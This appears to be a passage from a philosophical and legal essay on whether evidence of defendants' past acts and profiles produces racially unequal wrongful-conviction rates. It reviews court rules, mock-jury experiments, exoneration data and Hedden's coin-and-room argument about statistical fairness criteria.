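An editor of the journal that published the 2020 paper raised an objection with Di Bello and O'Neil. The editor argued that people who had a fair opportunity to avoid fitting a profile cannot complain of the extra risk it brings. A burglar, for example, chose to commit his earlier burglary, whereas nobody chooses to suffer abuse as a child.

Di Bello and O'Neil think that respecting innocent defendants as equals means setting aside most of their choices, though they concede that they have no argument that choices never matter. People choose whether to marry or go to college, but that seems a poor reason to expose those who don't to a higher risk of wrongful conviction. Di Bello and O'Neil extend this to illegal choices, since a person who has served a sentence for a crime has already been held accountable for it. They accept that the objection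 is more plausible for someone who has chosen to associate with members of a criminal organisation.

The reply that a defendant has already been punished for a crime does not cover every past act. In the Florida case, the earlier victim's parents confronted the defendant and agreed not to go to the police if he sought help from a minister. He had never been punished for those acts, so he could not say that the state was punishing him twice. His strongest complaint would be that, if he was innocent of the new charge, his guilt of something else should not have made the jury more willing to convict him.

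Choice also doesn't explain who ends up with a record. Two people may commit the same burglary when young, and the police may catch only the one who lives in a heavily patrolled neighbourhood. If both later face mistaken charges, the prosecution can use the earlier crime against one of them and not the other, although they made the same choice. Some people have a record because of a wrongful conviction and made no such choice.

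Even if the objection succeeds, it removes only part of the problem in the sexual battery case. The defendant could no longer object to evidence of his own similar acts, but he could still object to evidence about his violent childhood. Classification parity does not distinguish between the two kinds of evidence, so a court violates it whenever evidence of past acts produces a gap in error rates between races, even if the defendants acted freely.

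### The guilty people who would go free

Di Bello and O'Neil accept that excluding profile evidence leads to more mistaken acquittals. In the example of groups A and B, excluding the trait would raise the false negative rate in group A from 22% to 40%. Suppose the court tries 1,000 people from this group and 800 are guilty. Excluding the trait would then free 144 more guilty people and spare 8 innocent people from conviction, a ratio of 18 to 1. Someone who accepts Blackstone's ratio of ten to one as a limit would admit the evidence. If only 500 of the 1,000 were guilty, excluding the trait would free 90 more guilty people and spare 20 innocent people, a ratio of 4.5 to 1, so the same person would exclude the evidence.

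They regard equal protection as a right, so they do not rest their case on such a calculation. They consider the argument that a lower standard of proof might benefit people without college degrees overall, if most victims of guilty people without degrees also lack degrees. They reply that the state must justify a trial procedure to the people on trial. An ordinary citizen may be glad of tougher trials, but once he is an innocent defendant, a higher risk of mistaken conviction can't be in his interest.

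This leaves out people who are not on trial. Ross argues in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps* that refusing to rely on statistics can be a serious injustice to the person who was harmed. His examples are civil cases about drug companies and industrial negligence, where a losing defendant pays damages, so they don't transfer directly to a trial that may end in prison. But the victim in the sexual battery case also has a claim to be believed, and excluding the evidence would remove support that the jury might have found decisive. A right to equal risk does not determine how much weight a court should give this claim.

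Di Bello and O'Neil let other considerations override the right to equal protection in one situation. A defendant with a degree might want the jury to hear that graduates seldom commit the crime in question. Admitting this evidence would reduce the graduate's risk of wrongful conviction and leave innocent defendants without degrees at a relatively higher risk, which violates equal protection. Excluding it would equalize the risks only by increasing the risk to graduates. Di Bello and O'Neil think the graduate's right to due protection probably outweighs equal protection in this case, so the court should admit the evidence despite the unfairness. Incriminating profile evidence increases an innocent defendant's risk of wrongful conviction, so the right to due protection could not support admitting it.

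### Does a profile say anything about this crime?

The objection about guilty people assumes that profile evidence helps juries identify them. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026) reject that assumption in *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence*. Suppose that people with earlier convictions commit 80% of the burglaries in an area and make up 1% of its population. A burglar is then about 80 times as likely as an innocent person to have a record, so learning of a suspect's record seems to multiply the odds of guilt by 80. But the 80% describes burglaries in general, and a jury has to decide whether the defendant committed one particular burglary. Professionals who pick locks in wealthy streets during the day, for example, may be quite unlike other burglars. Since nobody knows what share of burglars of that kind have records, the authors argue, the jury can't tell how much, if at all, the record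 should count.

They illustrate this with four equally common kinds of burglary. People with records commit 40% of daytime burglaries in wealthy areas, 70% of nighttime burglaries in wealthy areas, 90% of daytime burglaries in poor areas and 95% of nighttime burglaries in poor areas. Based on the average of 74%, a defendant's record would multiply the odds of guilt by 74, but the right figure for a daytime burglary in a wealthy area is 40.

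Even a factor of 40 would raise a 50% probability of guilt to about 98%. The record would be worthless as evidence only if people with records committed just 1% of burglaries of the relevant kind, which is their share of the population. Uncertainty about the exact factor is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that the factor is close to one. The example therefore supports the claim that general statistics can exaggerate the weight of a profile, but not the stronger claim that a profile has no bearing on a particular crime.

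A more serious problem is that the 1% is the share of the whole population with a record, and defendants are not a random sample of the population. Police who have no other lead often start with known offenders. If they questioned nobody else, every defendant, guilty or innocent, would have a record, and the jury would learn nothing from it. In practice police will find some defendants in other ways, so a record may still be informative, but much less so than a comparison with the general population suggests.

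If Di Bello and colleagues are right, excluding the evidence would do little harm, because the jury would lose nothing that helps it find the guilty. But their claim also undermines an important step in Di Bello and O'Neil's 2020 argument, which is that profile evidence endangers innocent people who fit the profile even when jurors weigh it correctly. If its correct weight in a particular case is close to zero, rational jurors would ignore it, and it could endanger innocent defendants only when jurors give it more weight than it deserves.

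## What is known about past-acts evidence and wrongful convictions in real courts?

Researchers have used mock juries and records of real trials to study whether jurors give past acts more weight than they deserve, but nobody has directly measured how often past-acts evidence leads juries to convict innocent people. The number of such convictions also depends on the rules of evidence, which determine how often juries hear about past acts.

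### What courts admit

Rule 404 of the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence, which many states have copied, bars prosecutors from using a defendant's earlier acts to show that he has a certain character and therefore probably committed this crime too. In *Michelson v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court explained that such evidence is relevant but is thought to "weigh too much with the jury". Under Rule 403, judges exclude most other evidence only if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Rule 404's ban applies without that comparison.

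Rule 404(b) bars the prosecution from using a past act to argue that a defendant has a bad character and so probably committed the crime, but allows it to use the same act for another purpose, such as proving motive, intent, knowledge, identity or the absence of an accident. In the English case *Rex v. Smith* (1915), a man claimed that his wife had drowned in the bath by accident, and the court let the jury hear that two later wives had also drowned in their baths. *An Objective-Chance Exception to the Rule Against Character Evidence* (Bavli, 2022) argues that such evidence is character evidence, but so informative that judges look for ways around the ban.

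Judges also interpret the permitted purposes loosely when the evidence is much weaker. Many courts admit old drug convictions to prove that a defendant knew about the drugs in a new case, although the inference seems to depend on his being the kind of person who deals drugs. A 2020 amendment to Rule 404(b) was meant to stop this by requiring prosecutors to explain their reasoning in advance. In *Trial by Character*, Bavli (2026) found that as many as 40–48% of admissions under the rule still misapply it.

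If the defendant testifies, Rule 609 lets the prosecution reveal some of his earlier convictions to suggest that he is a liar. All but three states routinely allow this, according to *Reforming Prior Conviction Impeachment* (2023), a report by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. The judge tells jurors to use the convictions only to decide whether to believe him.

Congress lifted the ban for sexual crimes with Rules 413 and 414. They allow evidence that a defendant committed other sexual assaults or molested other children, even if he was never charged, and the jury may treat it as evidence of propensity. The rules took effect in 1995, four years after a Florida jury acquitted William Kennedy Smith of rape without hearing from three other women who had accused him. *Celebrity, Legal Reform, & Propensity Evidence* (Vernold, 2026) compares the public anger over that case with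 the reaction to Harvey Weinstein's case in New York. In 2024, the state's highest court overturned Weinstein's rape and sexual assault convictions because the trial judge had let three women testify about assaults that were not among the charges.

New York still relied on *People v. Molineux* (1901), whose exceptions resemble those in Rule 404(b). Two bills, A4992 in the Assembly and S9276 in the Senate, proposed to adopt the federal approach for sexual offences. The Senate bill would have let prosecutors show that a defendant "had a propensity to engage in similar wrongful acts", unless the judge found the evidence too prejudicial. Neither bill became law in the 2023–24 session. Vernold opposes them and would prefer a statute listing the situations in which prosecutors may use past acts.

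England went further with the Criminal Justice Act 2003, which lets the prosecution use evidence of a defendant's bad character if it is relevant to an important matter in dispute, including whether the defendant has a propensity to commit crimes of the kind charged. The judge must exclude the evidence if it would make the trial too unfair. These rules apply to burglary and fraud as well as sexual crimes. Laudan and Allen (2011), in *The Devastating Impact of Prior Crimes Evidence and Other Myths*, observe that in most developed legal systems, those who decide the verdict routinely learn of the defendant's record.

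### Experiments with mock juries

In *Convictions Based on Character*, Cicchini and White tested whether a judge's warning stops jurors from treating an earlier crime as evidence of character. They recruited 249 American adults online and gave them a written trial summary. In it, a woman fell asleep at a party and woke to find a man touching her. The defendant admitted standing over her to check that she was all right but denied touching her. Another man had been in the room earlier.

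For 124 participants, the prosecution and defence had formally agreed that the defendant was the man standing over her and that nobody else had come back into the room, so if there had been an assault, he must have committed it. The other 125 read instead that he had been convicted of a similar offence three years earlier. The judge told them to consider the conviction only on the question of identity and not to conclude that he was a bad person.

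| | Formal agreement on identity | Earlier conviction and warning |
|---|---|---|
| Voted guilty | 41 of 124 = 33.1% | 60 of 125 = 48.0% |
| Average confidence in the verdict, out of 10 | 6.4 | 7.0 |

If participants had followed the warning, those who read about the earlier conviction should have convicted no more often than the others. An agreement establishes who the man was, while a similar crime three years earlier is only weak evidence of his identity. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.016).

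However, the study does not measure the effect of adding a conviction to an otherwise identical case, because every participant received some extra evidence about identity. The agreement may even have helped the defendant by making him look candid. Participants also decided alone and read only one story.

The experiment shows that people used the conviction in a way the judge had forbidden, but not that they gave it too much weight. A man previously convicted of the same kind of assault may well be more likely to be guilty. Researchers can't show that jurors overestimate such evidence without knowing how much it should raise the probability of guilt, and an invented case doesn't provide that figure.

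Sevier (2019), in *Legitimizing Character Evidence*, reached a more favourable view of jurors from three experiments with more than 1,200 participants. Participants gave propensity evidence significantly less weight than most other evidence. They also considered how often the defendant had done such things, over what period, and how similar the acts were to the alleged crime. They thought trials that included the evidence were fairer. But they could still have given past acts too much weight, if such acts deserve very little.

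Laudan and Allen review about ten other experiments, which had mixed results. In one, 40% of mock jurors who knew the defendant had a criminal record voted to convict, compared with 17% of those who did not know. In another, the difference disappeared after the jurors deliberated. In a study by the British psychologist Sally Lloyd-Bostock, the conviction rate was 22.2% among jurors who heard nothing about a record, 22.9% among those who heard of a recent similar conviction, and 2.9% among those who heard of a recent conviction for a different kind of crime. Laudan and Allen suggest that jurors who hear nothing assume the worst, and are relieved to learn that the defendant's past crimes were different.

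Laudan and Allen also object that most of these experiments use finely balanced cases. If jurors are almost sure enough to convict, any further evidence may persuade them, and nobody would say that jurors overvalued a second eyewitness because her testimony tipped a close case. This is a good reply to the claim that jurors misjudge past acts, but it does not make the effect harmless, because wrongful convictions by juries presumably often happen in close cases.

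### Records of real trials

The best data come from 358 felony trials in four American cities in 2000 and 2001. The National Center for State Courts collected questionnaires from the judges and jurors, and Eisenberg and Hans analysed them in *Taking a Stand on Taking the Stand* (2009). About 60% of defendants without a record testified, compared with 45% of those with one. Juries learned of a defendant's record in about half the trials when he testified and in 9% when he did not.

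Laudan and Allen use this analysis to argue that revealing a record makes little difference. These were the conviction rates for defendants with records:

| | Jury did not learn of the record | Jury learned of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant stayed silent | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Defendant testified | 76.6% | 77.8% |

Juries convicted about 56% of defendants without records. Defendants with records were much more likely to be convicted, even if the jury never heard about the record.

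One explanation is that jurors guess which defendants have records. A defendant with a clean record will usually make sure the jury knows it, so jurors may suspect anyone who doesn't. As evidence, Laudan and Allen report that juries convicted defendants who had no record but stayed silent about as often as defendants with records, and 71% more often than record-free defendants who testified. Bellin (2018), in *The Silence Penalty*, ran an experiment with 400 mock jurors and likewise concluded that silence harms a defendant about as much as a criminal record does. Laudan and Allen therefore think courts should routinely tell juries about records, partly to protect innocent people who have none. Another explanation is that police and prosecutors build stronger cases against people with records.

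The similar conviction rates are weaker evidence than they look, because the records that juries heard about were not chosen at random. A defence lawyer is more likely to keep a client from testifying if his record would be very damaging, so the records that came out may have been the less harmful ones. Laudan and Allen reply that lawyers would need astonishing foresight to produce rates that match so closely.

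The samples are also small. Only about a dozen silent defendants had records that the jury knew about, so one different verdict would have changed their conviction rate by about eight points. Among silent and testifying defendants together, juries acquitted 23.9% of those with unknown records and 20.3% of the 74 with known ones. That difference has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the data are consistent with either no effect or one nearly as large as the 15 points in Cicchini and White's experiment.

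Averages can also hide an effect in a particular kind of case. Eisenberg and Hans found that learning of a record made juries more likely to convict when the other evidence was weak. As Colb (2009) describes their results in *Prior Convictions at Criminal Trials*, juries seemed to require less evidence before convicting, rather than counting the record as further evidence of guilt. Laudan and Allen think this would be reasonable, since freeing a habitual criminal by mistake may do more harm than freeing a first offender. Colb objects that such a jury is deciding whether the defendant is the sort of person to lock up as a precaution, rather than whether he committed a particular act.

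Lowering the standard of proof for people with records raises the false positive rate among them, even if jurors correctly judge how likely each defendant is to be guilty. This matters for the dispute over whether a profile is relevant to a particular crime, because jurors could consider a record irrelevant to guilt and still convict more readily because of it.

An older figure suggests a larger effect. *The American Jury* (Kalven and Zeisel, 1966), cited in Hornstein's *Between Rock and a Hard Place* (1997), reported that the chance of acquittal in evenly balanced cases fell from 65% to 38% when the jury knew of earlier convictions. But Laudan and Allen point out that Kalven and Zeisel put defendants with records in the no-record group if they testified or managed to hide their past. The defendants left in the group with records had all chosen not to testify, so the drop combines the effects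 of having a record and of not testifying.

A past conviction can also harm a defendant by discouraging him from testifying, even if the jury doesn't hear of it before deciding guilt. In 1985, prosecutors in New Orleans charged John Thompson with a murder and an unrelated attempted robbery, and tried the robbery first. The jury convicted him. He did not testify at the murder trial, because the prosecution could then have revealed the robbery conviction, and the court sentenced him to death. In 1999, an investigator found a laboratory report, which prosecutors had kept from the defence, showing that the robber's blood type was different from Thompson's. A new jury acquitted Thompson of the murder in 2003.

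Among defendants with records whom DNA evidence later cleared, 91% had not testified, compared with 55% of all defendants with records in the four-city data. The reason their lawyers gave most often was fear that the jury would learn of the record. Juries had convicted all of these exonerees, so the figures do not show how many innocent people with records testified and went free.

### Who has a past that prosecutors can use?

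Past-acts evidence makes false positive rates differ between races only if innocent defendants of one race more often have a past that counts against them, or if juries treat the same past differently. Criminal records are unevenly spread across races in the American population. Shannon and colleagues estimated in *The Growth, Scope, and Spatial Distribution of People With Felony Records in the United States* (2017) that 8% of all adults and 33% of black men had a felony conviction by 2010. In New York, according to Vernold, black people make up 49% of prisoners but about 17.5% of residents, so they are about four and a half times as likely as other New Yorkers to be in prison.

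How much of the racial gap in criminal records comes from policing depends on the crime. Black and white Americans use marijuana at similar rates, but the American Civil Liberties Union calculated in 2020 that black people were 3.6 times as likely to be arrested for possessing it. For serious violence, arrests can be checked against victims' descriptions of their attackers. The Bureau of Justice Statistics did this for 2018 and found no significant difference by race between people arrested for serious non-fatal violence and the offenders victims described. Unequal policing therefore probably explains much more of the racial gap in drug records than in records for robbery or serious assault. Yet courts have been especially willing to admit old convictions in drug cases, despite Rule 404.

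The population figures may exaggerate the racial gap in criminal records among defendants. According to Laudan and Allen, between half and three quarters of Americans who go to trial have a criminal record, because the police and prosecutors rarely pick people at random. If most defendants of every race have one, the racial gap among defendants could be far smaller than in the population. Classification parity depends on the share of innocent defendants of each race who have a criminal record. Laudan and Allen's figures do not divide defendants by race, and trial records do not reliably show which defendants are innocent.

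The evidence about childhood maltreatment is weaker. Di Bello and colleagues cite the fourth National Incidence Study, a 2010 report to Congress, which found serious harm nearly twice as common among black children as among white children. Its researchers asked professionals such as teachers, nurses and police officers about children they thought had been mistreated, so the study includes cases that child-protection agencies never investigated. But the racial comparison depends on those professionals judging families of different races alike. Earlier rounds of the study found no significant racial difference. Since maltreatment was much more common in poor households, part of the gap probably reflects poverty.

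American prosecutors also have far less opportunity to use a defendant's violent childhood as evidence than his criminal record. Rule 609 covers convictions, and Rules 413 and 414 cover things the defendant did. The general ban on character evidence applies to evidence that he suffered abuse and is therefore the type to commit it.

### Can the same record count for more against some defendants?

Even if records were evenly spread, jurors might treat them unequally. Bavli (2023), in *Character Evidence as a Conduit for Implicit Bias*, argues that character evidence brings jurors' prejudices into the verdict. His argument uses a principle from Bayesian statistics, the branch that studies how to combine existing beliefs with new evidence. A person should give each of the two a weight in proportion to its precision, meaning how little uncertainty it leaves about the question. If a and b are the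 precision of the existing belief and of the new evidence,

new belief = (a × existing belief + b × new evidence) / (a + b)

Suppose a juror judges how violent people are on a scale from 0 to 100. Because of a stereotype, she starts at 60 for one defendant and 40 for another. She then learns that both have the same old conviction for assault, which by itself suggests a score of 80. If the conviction is as precise as her starting belief, she ends at 70 for the first defendant and 60 for the second, so half of the original difference remains. If the conviction were nine times as precise, she would end at 78 and 76.

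Bavli claims that questions about character are usually like the imprecise case. Evidence about whether the defendant threw a punch can be quite exact, so a juror's stereotypes have little influence on the answer. A few past acts are poor evidence of his character, so the juror relies more on an impression formed since the defendant walked into the courtroom. The juror then combines this judgment with the rest of the evidence to reach a verdict. By the same principle, the judgment should matter most when the rest of the evidence is weak, which is where Eisenberg and Hans found an effect.

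If this is right, two innocent defendants with identical records can face different risks of conviction because of their race, accent or appearance. But Bavli's argument is a model supported by general research on stereotypes, not by a comparison of verdicts. Cicchini and White deliberately left race out of their case, so their experiment can't test Bavli's argument. A suitable experiment would vary the defendant's race and record independently and measure whether the record raised convictions more for one race than for another.

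Excluding the evidence might not remove the bias either. If jurors guess at records they have not heard about, as Laudan and Allen think, race may influence their guesses. A black defendant with one old shoplifting conviction might then do better if the jury knew his actual record. Simon-Kerr argues in *A New Baseline for Character Evidence* (2023) that the existing rules mostly protect people who have no record and who look and speak as jurors expect respectable people to. These defendants can testify without fear of Rule 609, while jurors form bad impressions of other defendants from their manner or appearance, which the ban on character evidence does not cover.

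### What exonerations measure

The National Registry of Exonerations lists people who were convicted in American courts and have been cleared since 1989. *Race and Wrongful Convictions in the United States* (Gross and colleagues, 2022) analyzes its first 3,200 cases. Black people were 13.6% of the population and 53% of those exonerated. The report concludes that innocent black Americans were about seven times as likely as innocent white Americans to be wrongly convicted of a serious crime. The figure was about 7.5 times for murder, nearly 8 times for sexual assault and 19 times for drug crimes. It also estimates that, among people convicted of murder, black people were about 80% more likely to be innocent than others.

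The ratio of seven compares the populations' exonerations per capita. Since almost everyone is innocent of any given crime, it is roughly a ratio of false positive rates for the whole system, from the first police suspicion to the verdict. It includes the effect of who becomes a suspect, so it can be very high even if juries treat all innocent defendants alike. The 80% figure compares false discovery rates, the shares of convicted people who are innocent. Neither figure compares false positive rates at trial, which would require the number of innocent people whom juries acquitted. No registry counts them, because an acquittal does not establish innocence and nobody normally investigates further.

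A hypothetical example shows how much this missing number matters. Suppose courts try 1,000 people from each of two groups for murder and convict 750 from each. In group M, 4% of the convicted are innocent, close to the 4.1% that Gross and colleagues estimated in 2014 as the minimum for people sentenced to death. In group N, 7.2% of the convicted are innocent, a share 80% higher than in group M.

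| | Group M | Group N |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people convicted | 30 | 54 |
| False positive rate if all 250 acquitted people are innocent | 30 of 280 = 10.7% | 54 of 304 = 17.8% |
| False positive rate if half of them are innocent | 30 of 155 = 19.4% | 54 of 179 = 30.2% |
| False positive rate if a tenth of them are innocent | 30 of 55 = 54.5% | 54 of 79 = 68.4% |

If the acquitted are equally likely to be innocent in both groups, group N has the higher false positive rate. But if all of group N's acquitted defendants are innocent and only half of group M's are, group M has the higher rate, at 19.4% versus 17.8%. We cannot tell from the exonerations alone which group's innocent defendants are more likely to be convicted.

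Comparisons for a single state raise the same problem. According to Vernold, the registry listed 24 black men exonerated of sexual assault in New York as of October 2025, 57% of the total, and 11 white men, or 26%. Vernold takes this as evidence of "shockingly disproportionate" wrongful convictions. The 57% figure is far above black people's share of the state's residents (17.5%) but only modestly above their share of its prisoners (49%). To compare risks at trial, one would need to know the share of black men among all innocent people tried for sexual assault.

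Exonerations are also an incomplete record of wrongful convictions. They depend on lawyers taking up a case and on evidence surviving, and they are more likely after long sentences and when DNA can establish innocence. If these conditions differ by race, the ratios will be too high or too low.

The registry is even less useful for studying past-acts evidence, because its list of causes of wrongful convictions has headings such as mistaken identification, false confession, perjury, misleading forensic evidence and official misconduct, but none for the use of a defendant's past. Gross and colleagues attribute much of the racial gap in sexual assault cases to white victims who misidentified black men. That part of the gap would exist even if no jury heard about a defendant's record.

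Researchers could, in principle, collect better data. They could test the stored biological evidence from a random sample of old trials, including acquittals. This would reveal the truth for some rapes and murders, if the police kept the evidence after an acquittal, but for few robberies or frauds. Researchers could also stage a theft so that they know who did it, hold mock trials of guilty and innocent volunteers, and vary whether the jury hears about a record. This would measure the false positive rate directly, though under artificial conditions. Comparing the verdict with the judge's own opinion is easier, and the four-city study collected both, but a judge who knows about a record may make the same mistake as a jury that does.

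Existing figures allow a rough estimate of how much revealing defendants' records could contribute to a racial gap in false positive rates at trial. Suppose that half of innocent defendants face a close enough case for a record to matter, and that 70% of innocent black defendants have a record, compared with 50% of innocent white defendants. Suppose also that the jury learns of a record in a third of cases, as Laudan and Allen estimate, and that this raises the chance of conviction by 15 points, as in Cicchini and White's experiment. The false positive rate would then be 0.5 × 0.2 × 1/3 × 15, or half a percentage point, higher for black defendants. If jurors always guessed correctly who had a record and reacted in the same way, the gap would be 1.5 points. The first three numbers are only assumptions, and the gap would be wider if more cases were close or the racial difference in records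 were larger. But for an innocent defendant of either race whose record came out in a close case, the chance of conviction would rise by the full 15 points.

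## Can error rates differ although nobody is treated unfairly?

Suppose researchers could measure false positive rates at trial and found a higher rate for one race. The courts would have violated classification parity, but some philosophers think they might not have treated anybody unfairly. The best-known argument for this is a thought experiment by Brian Hedden, in which two groups have different error rates although nobody seems to have grounds for complaint.

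### Coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden imagines a population in which each person is randomly given a coin and then, in a separate random draw, assigned to room A or room B. The coins are biased to different degrees, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The obvious method is to predict heads if the labeled chance is above 50% and tails if it is below. No method could make better predictions, and this one ignores the rooms.

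Room A contains 12 people whose coins have a 75% chance of heads and 8 whose coins have a 12.5% chance. Room B contains 10 people with 60% coins and 10 with 40% coins. To keep the sums simple, Hedden assumes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels lead one to expect. If heads is the positive outcome, these are the results:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (people whose coin lands heads) | 9 + 1 = 10 of 20 | 6 + 4 = 10 of 20 |
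| People for whom the method predicts heads | 12 | 10 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 = 30% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 = 10% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| Correct share of the heads predictions | 9 of 12 = 75% | 6 of 10 = 60% |
| All mistakes | 4 of 20 = 20% | 8 of 20 = 40% |

Base rates largely explained the gap for COMPAS, but they cannot explain it here, because they are equal in the two rooms. Hedden finds that this example violates ten of eleven statistical criteria of fairness, including classification parity, statistical parity and equality of Hellman's ratio of the two error rates, which is 3 in room A and 1 in room B. The one it satisfies is calibration, because a coin with a 75% label lands heads 75% of the time in either room.

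Hedden concludes that fairness does not require equal error rates. He also rejects the weaker view that a gap in error rates always counts somewhat against a procedure, even if other considerations outweigh it. He says the coin method is perfectly fair, so the gap does not count against it at all.

Someone might object that predictions about coins can't be unfair because they do nothing to anybody. Hedden replies that we could attach payoffs to them. If everyone for whom the method predicts heads had to pay $100, a person whose coin lands tails would have a 40% risk of paying by mistake in room B and a 30% risk in room A. Hedden would still see this as bad luck rather than unfairness. The version with payoffs is the one that matters for criminal trials, where a guilty verdict is itself a decision to punish.

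### Why one threshold produces two error rates

The method is wrong about a quarter of the people with 75% coins, an eighth of those with 12.5% coins and two fifths of everybody in room B. The error rate is higher in room B because its cases are harder. A case is marginal if it lies close to the threshold, and a group with more marginal cases will have more errors even if the threshold is the same for everyone. Writers on discrimination call this the problem of infra-marginality, because error rates also depend on the clear cases far from the threshold. Hedden traces it to a 2002 article by the legal scholar Ian Ayres on tests for racial bias in policing, and credits Corbett-Davies and Goel with bringing it into the debate about algorithms.

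The police tests compare how often searches succeed, which can mislead. Suppose officers search every driver who has at least a 20% chance of carrying drugs. Half of the white drivers they search have a 20% chance and half have an 80% chance, so half of these searches find drugs. All the black drivers they search have a 30% chance, so 30% of these searches find drugs. Of the drivers searched, those least likely to carry drugs are white, but an observer comparing the success rates might infer that officers search black drivers on weaker suspicion.

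The LessWrong post *appearing unfair in the wrong direction* groups this comparison, known as the outcome test, with Northpointe's defence of COMPAS. Infra-marginality is therefore a problem for both sides of that dispute. Hedden's rooms differ both in their error rates and in how often a prediction of heads is correct.

Corbett-Davies and Goel would instead compare the marginal cases. In their view, the least suspicious black person whom a fair system flags should be as suspicious as the least suspicious white person it flags. The coin method passes this test because it uses a threshold of 50% in both rooms. A court would pass if the weakest evidence that leads to conviction were equally strong for every race. But jurors do not put a number on the evidence, and Hedden admits that people will always disagree about which real cases are marginal.

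### Two classes and two counties

Long makes a similar argument with a more everyday example. A teacher grades the final papers of two classes using the same rubric, and each paper truly deserves either an A or a B. The teacher's B grades are correct 80% of the time in both classes.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
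| Bs that the teacher gives | 10 | 20 |
| Bs that should have been As | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers that get a B | 2 of 20 = 10% | 4 of 10 = 40% |

Filbert, who is in class 2, deserved an A and got a B. He complains that the grading was unfair to his class, because a good student there was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as one in class 1. Long thinks Filbert can complain about the mistake, but not about unfairness to class 2. The teacher would have given his paper the same grade in class 1, so he has no reason to wish he had been there. Long argues that members of a group can't complain that an inequality is unfair if it gives them no reason to prefer belonging to the other group.

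Long strengthens the argument by making the teacher slightly harsher towards class 1. She now gives that class 12 Bs, of which only 75% are right. The share of its A papers that get a B rises to 15%, still far below class 2's 40%. Filbert should now be glad to be in class 2, despite its higher false positive rate.

Equalising the rates would also create many new errors. To bring class 2's error rate down to 10%, the teacher would have to correct three of its four wrong Bs. If she cannot tell which Bs are wrong, she would have to raise about 15 of the 20 to an A, and about 12 of those As would be undeserved.

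Long's example doesn't explain why the error rates differ, and the reason matters for whether the grading is fair. If the teacher's mistakes depended only on the grade a paper deserved, A papers would be equally likely to be misgraded in both classes. The same teacher misgrades 10% of the A papers in one class and 40% in class 2, so unless the difference is due to chance, the A papers in class 2 must be harder to recognise. They may only just deserve an A, in which case hardly anyone would object. But suppose many students in class 2 learned English late, and the rubric takes off marks for small language mistakes that don't affect the quality of an argument. Filbert's paper would still get a B in either class, but he could reasonably complain that the rubric is bad at recognising good work by students like him.

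Filbert's lack of a reason to change classes therefore doesn't settle whether the grading is fair. Long imagines moving the same paper to another class, but the evidence against a defendant might have been different if he had been of another race.

The philosopher Fabian Beigang describes a system that relies on age and looks biased against a religion in one county and in its favour in another. As an invented example, suppose that 60% of young offenders and 20% of older ones reoffend, whatever their religion, and that the system flags all the young ones. In the northern county, 60 of every 100 offenders who belong to the religion are young, compared with 40 of every 100 others. In the southern county, these proportions are reversed.

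| False positive rate | Members of the religion | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Northern county | 24 of 56 = 43% | 16 of 64 = 25% |
| Southern county | 16 of 64 = 25% | 24 of 56 = 43% |

It would be odd to call one rule, applied the same way everywhere, prejudiced against the religion in the north and in favour of it in the south. The example is therefore a good reply to anyone who treats a gap in error rates as proof that the system is prejudiced. It is a weaker reply to Loi and colleagues, who already accept that a stable link between age and religion can make a system unfair to a religious group without any prejudice. They could say that the system is unfair to members of the religion in the north and to everyone else in the south, since the lower rate in the south does not help members in the north.

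### Rooms are not races

Søgaard and co-authors, and also Lazar and Stone, object that rooms are not like races. Many defenders of classification parity apply it only to socially salient groups. Being sent to room B for a coin toss doesn't change how anyone's life goes, so the people in that room are not such a group, and a gap in error rates between the rooms does not violate the restricted criterion.

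Hedden accepts that race, unlike a room, has been a basis of oppression and influences both how people behave and what features they have. But he argues that even an unrealistic example of a fair procedure with unequal error rates refutes the claim that fairness requires equal ones. In his more realistic version, a calibrated system predicts something like loan defaults, using features that people have partly because of past injustice, and these people are then assigned to rooms at random. The rooms' error rates may differ, but the system still isn't unfair to anyone because of their room.

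This version answers the objection that coins are too tidy, but not the objection about groups, because the groups are still people sorted into rooms. One counterexample refutes a principle about all groups, but neither Di Bello and colleagues nor Loi and colleagues hold such a principle.

Hedden's supporters can ask why a gap that has no moral weight between rooms should have any when the groups are socially salient, as races are. One possible answer is that people have the same race at every institution they deal with. A person in room B faces a 40% risk once, but a member of a disadvantaged race may face a higher risk of mistakes from the police, lenders and employers as well as from the courts, and each mistake makes the next one harder to bear.

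Hedden would probably accept that this accumulation is bad, but deny that it makes the prediction unfair. He compares it to a congestion charge that reduces traffic but costs poor drivers a larger share of their income. He thinks a city should keep the charge and cut poor people's taxes, rather than complicate the charge. Similarly, he would often leave a predictive system alone and reduce inequality somewhere else. This is harder to do for wrongful convictions than for car journeys, because a state can compensate only the wrongly imprisoned people it discovers.

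Hedden defines all the criteria in terms of expected rates. Before anyone in his example has received a coin, a person going to room B has exactly the same expected risk of a mistake as a person going to room A. The gap appears only after the random draws happen to put the unclear coins in one room. Judged before the draws, the procedure satisfies classification parity. The racial differences that worry critics of the courts, however, do not come from a random draw, and lawmakers can often predict which group will have the higher rate.

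Hedden could repair the example by dropping the second draw and sending everybody with an unclear coin to room B. The gap would then be predictable, and reading the labels would still seem fair, so the example does not depend entirely on randomness. But without the random draw, the procedure resembles Long's two classes, where our judgment depends on why one group's cases are less clear.

### Predicting people from other people

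The information also differs, since a coin's label gives the chance for that coin, while a risk score gives how often other people with similar answers have reoffended. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a paper by Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi that builds on this difference. They accept Hedden's argument where predictions rely on data about one individual, but deny that it has much bearing on the systems used in practice, which make predictions about one person from data about many. They argue that the two kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints.

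Fleisher replies in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* that the example can easily be changed to meet this objection. Suppose the coins come from a factory, and all the coins in one production run have the same bias. The label on a coin now records how earlier coins from its run have landed. Suppose too that the predictions decide who gets a scarce good, which society has chosen to distribute by lottery and not by merit. The method now judges each coin from data about other coins, and the result matters to people, but the method still seems fair.

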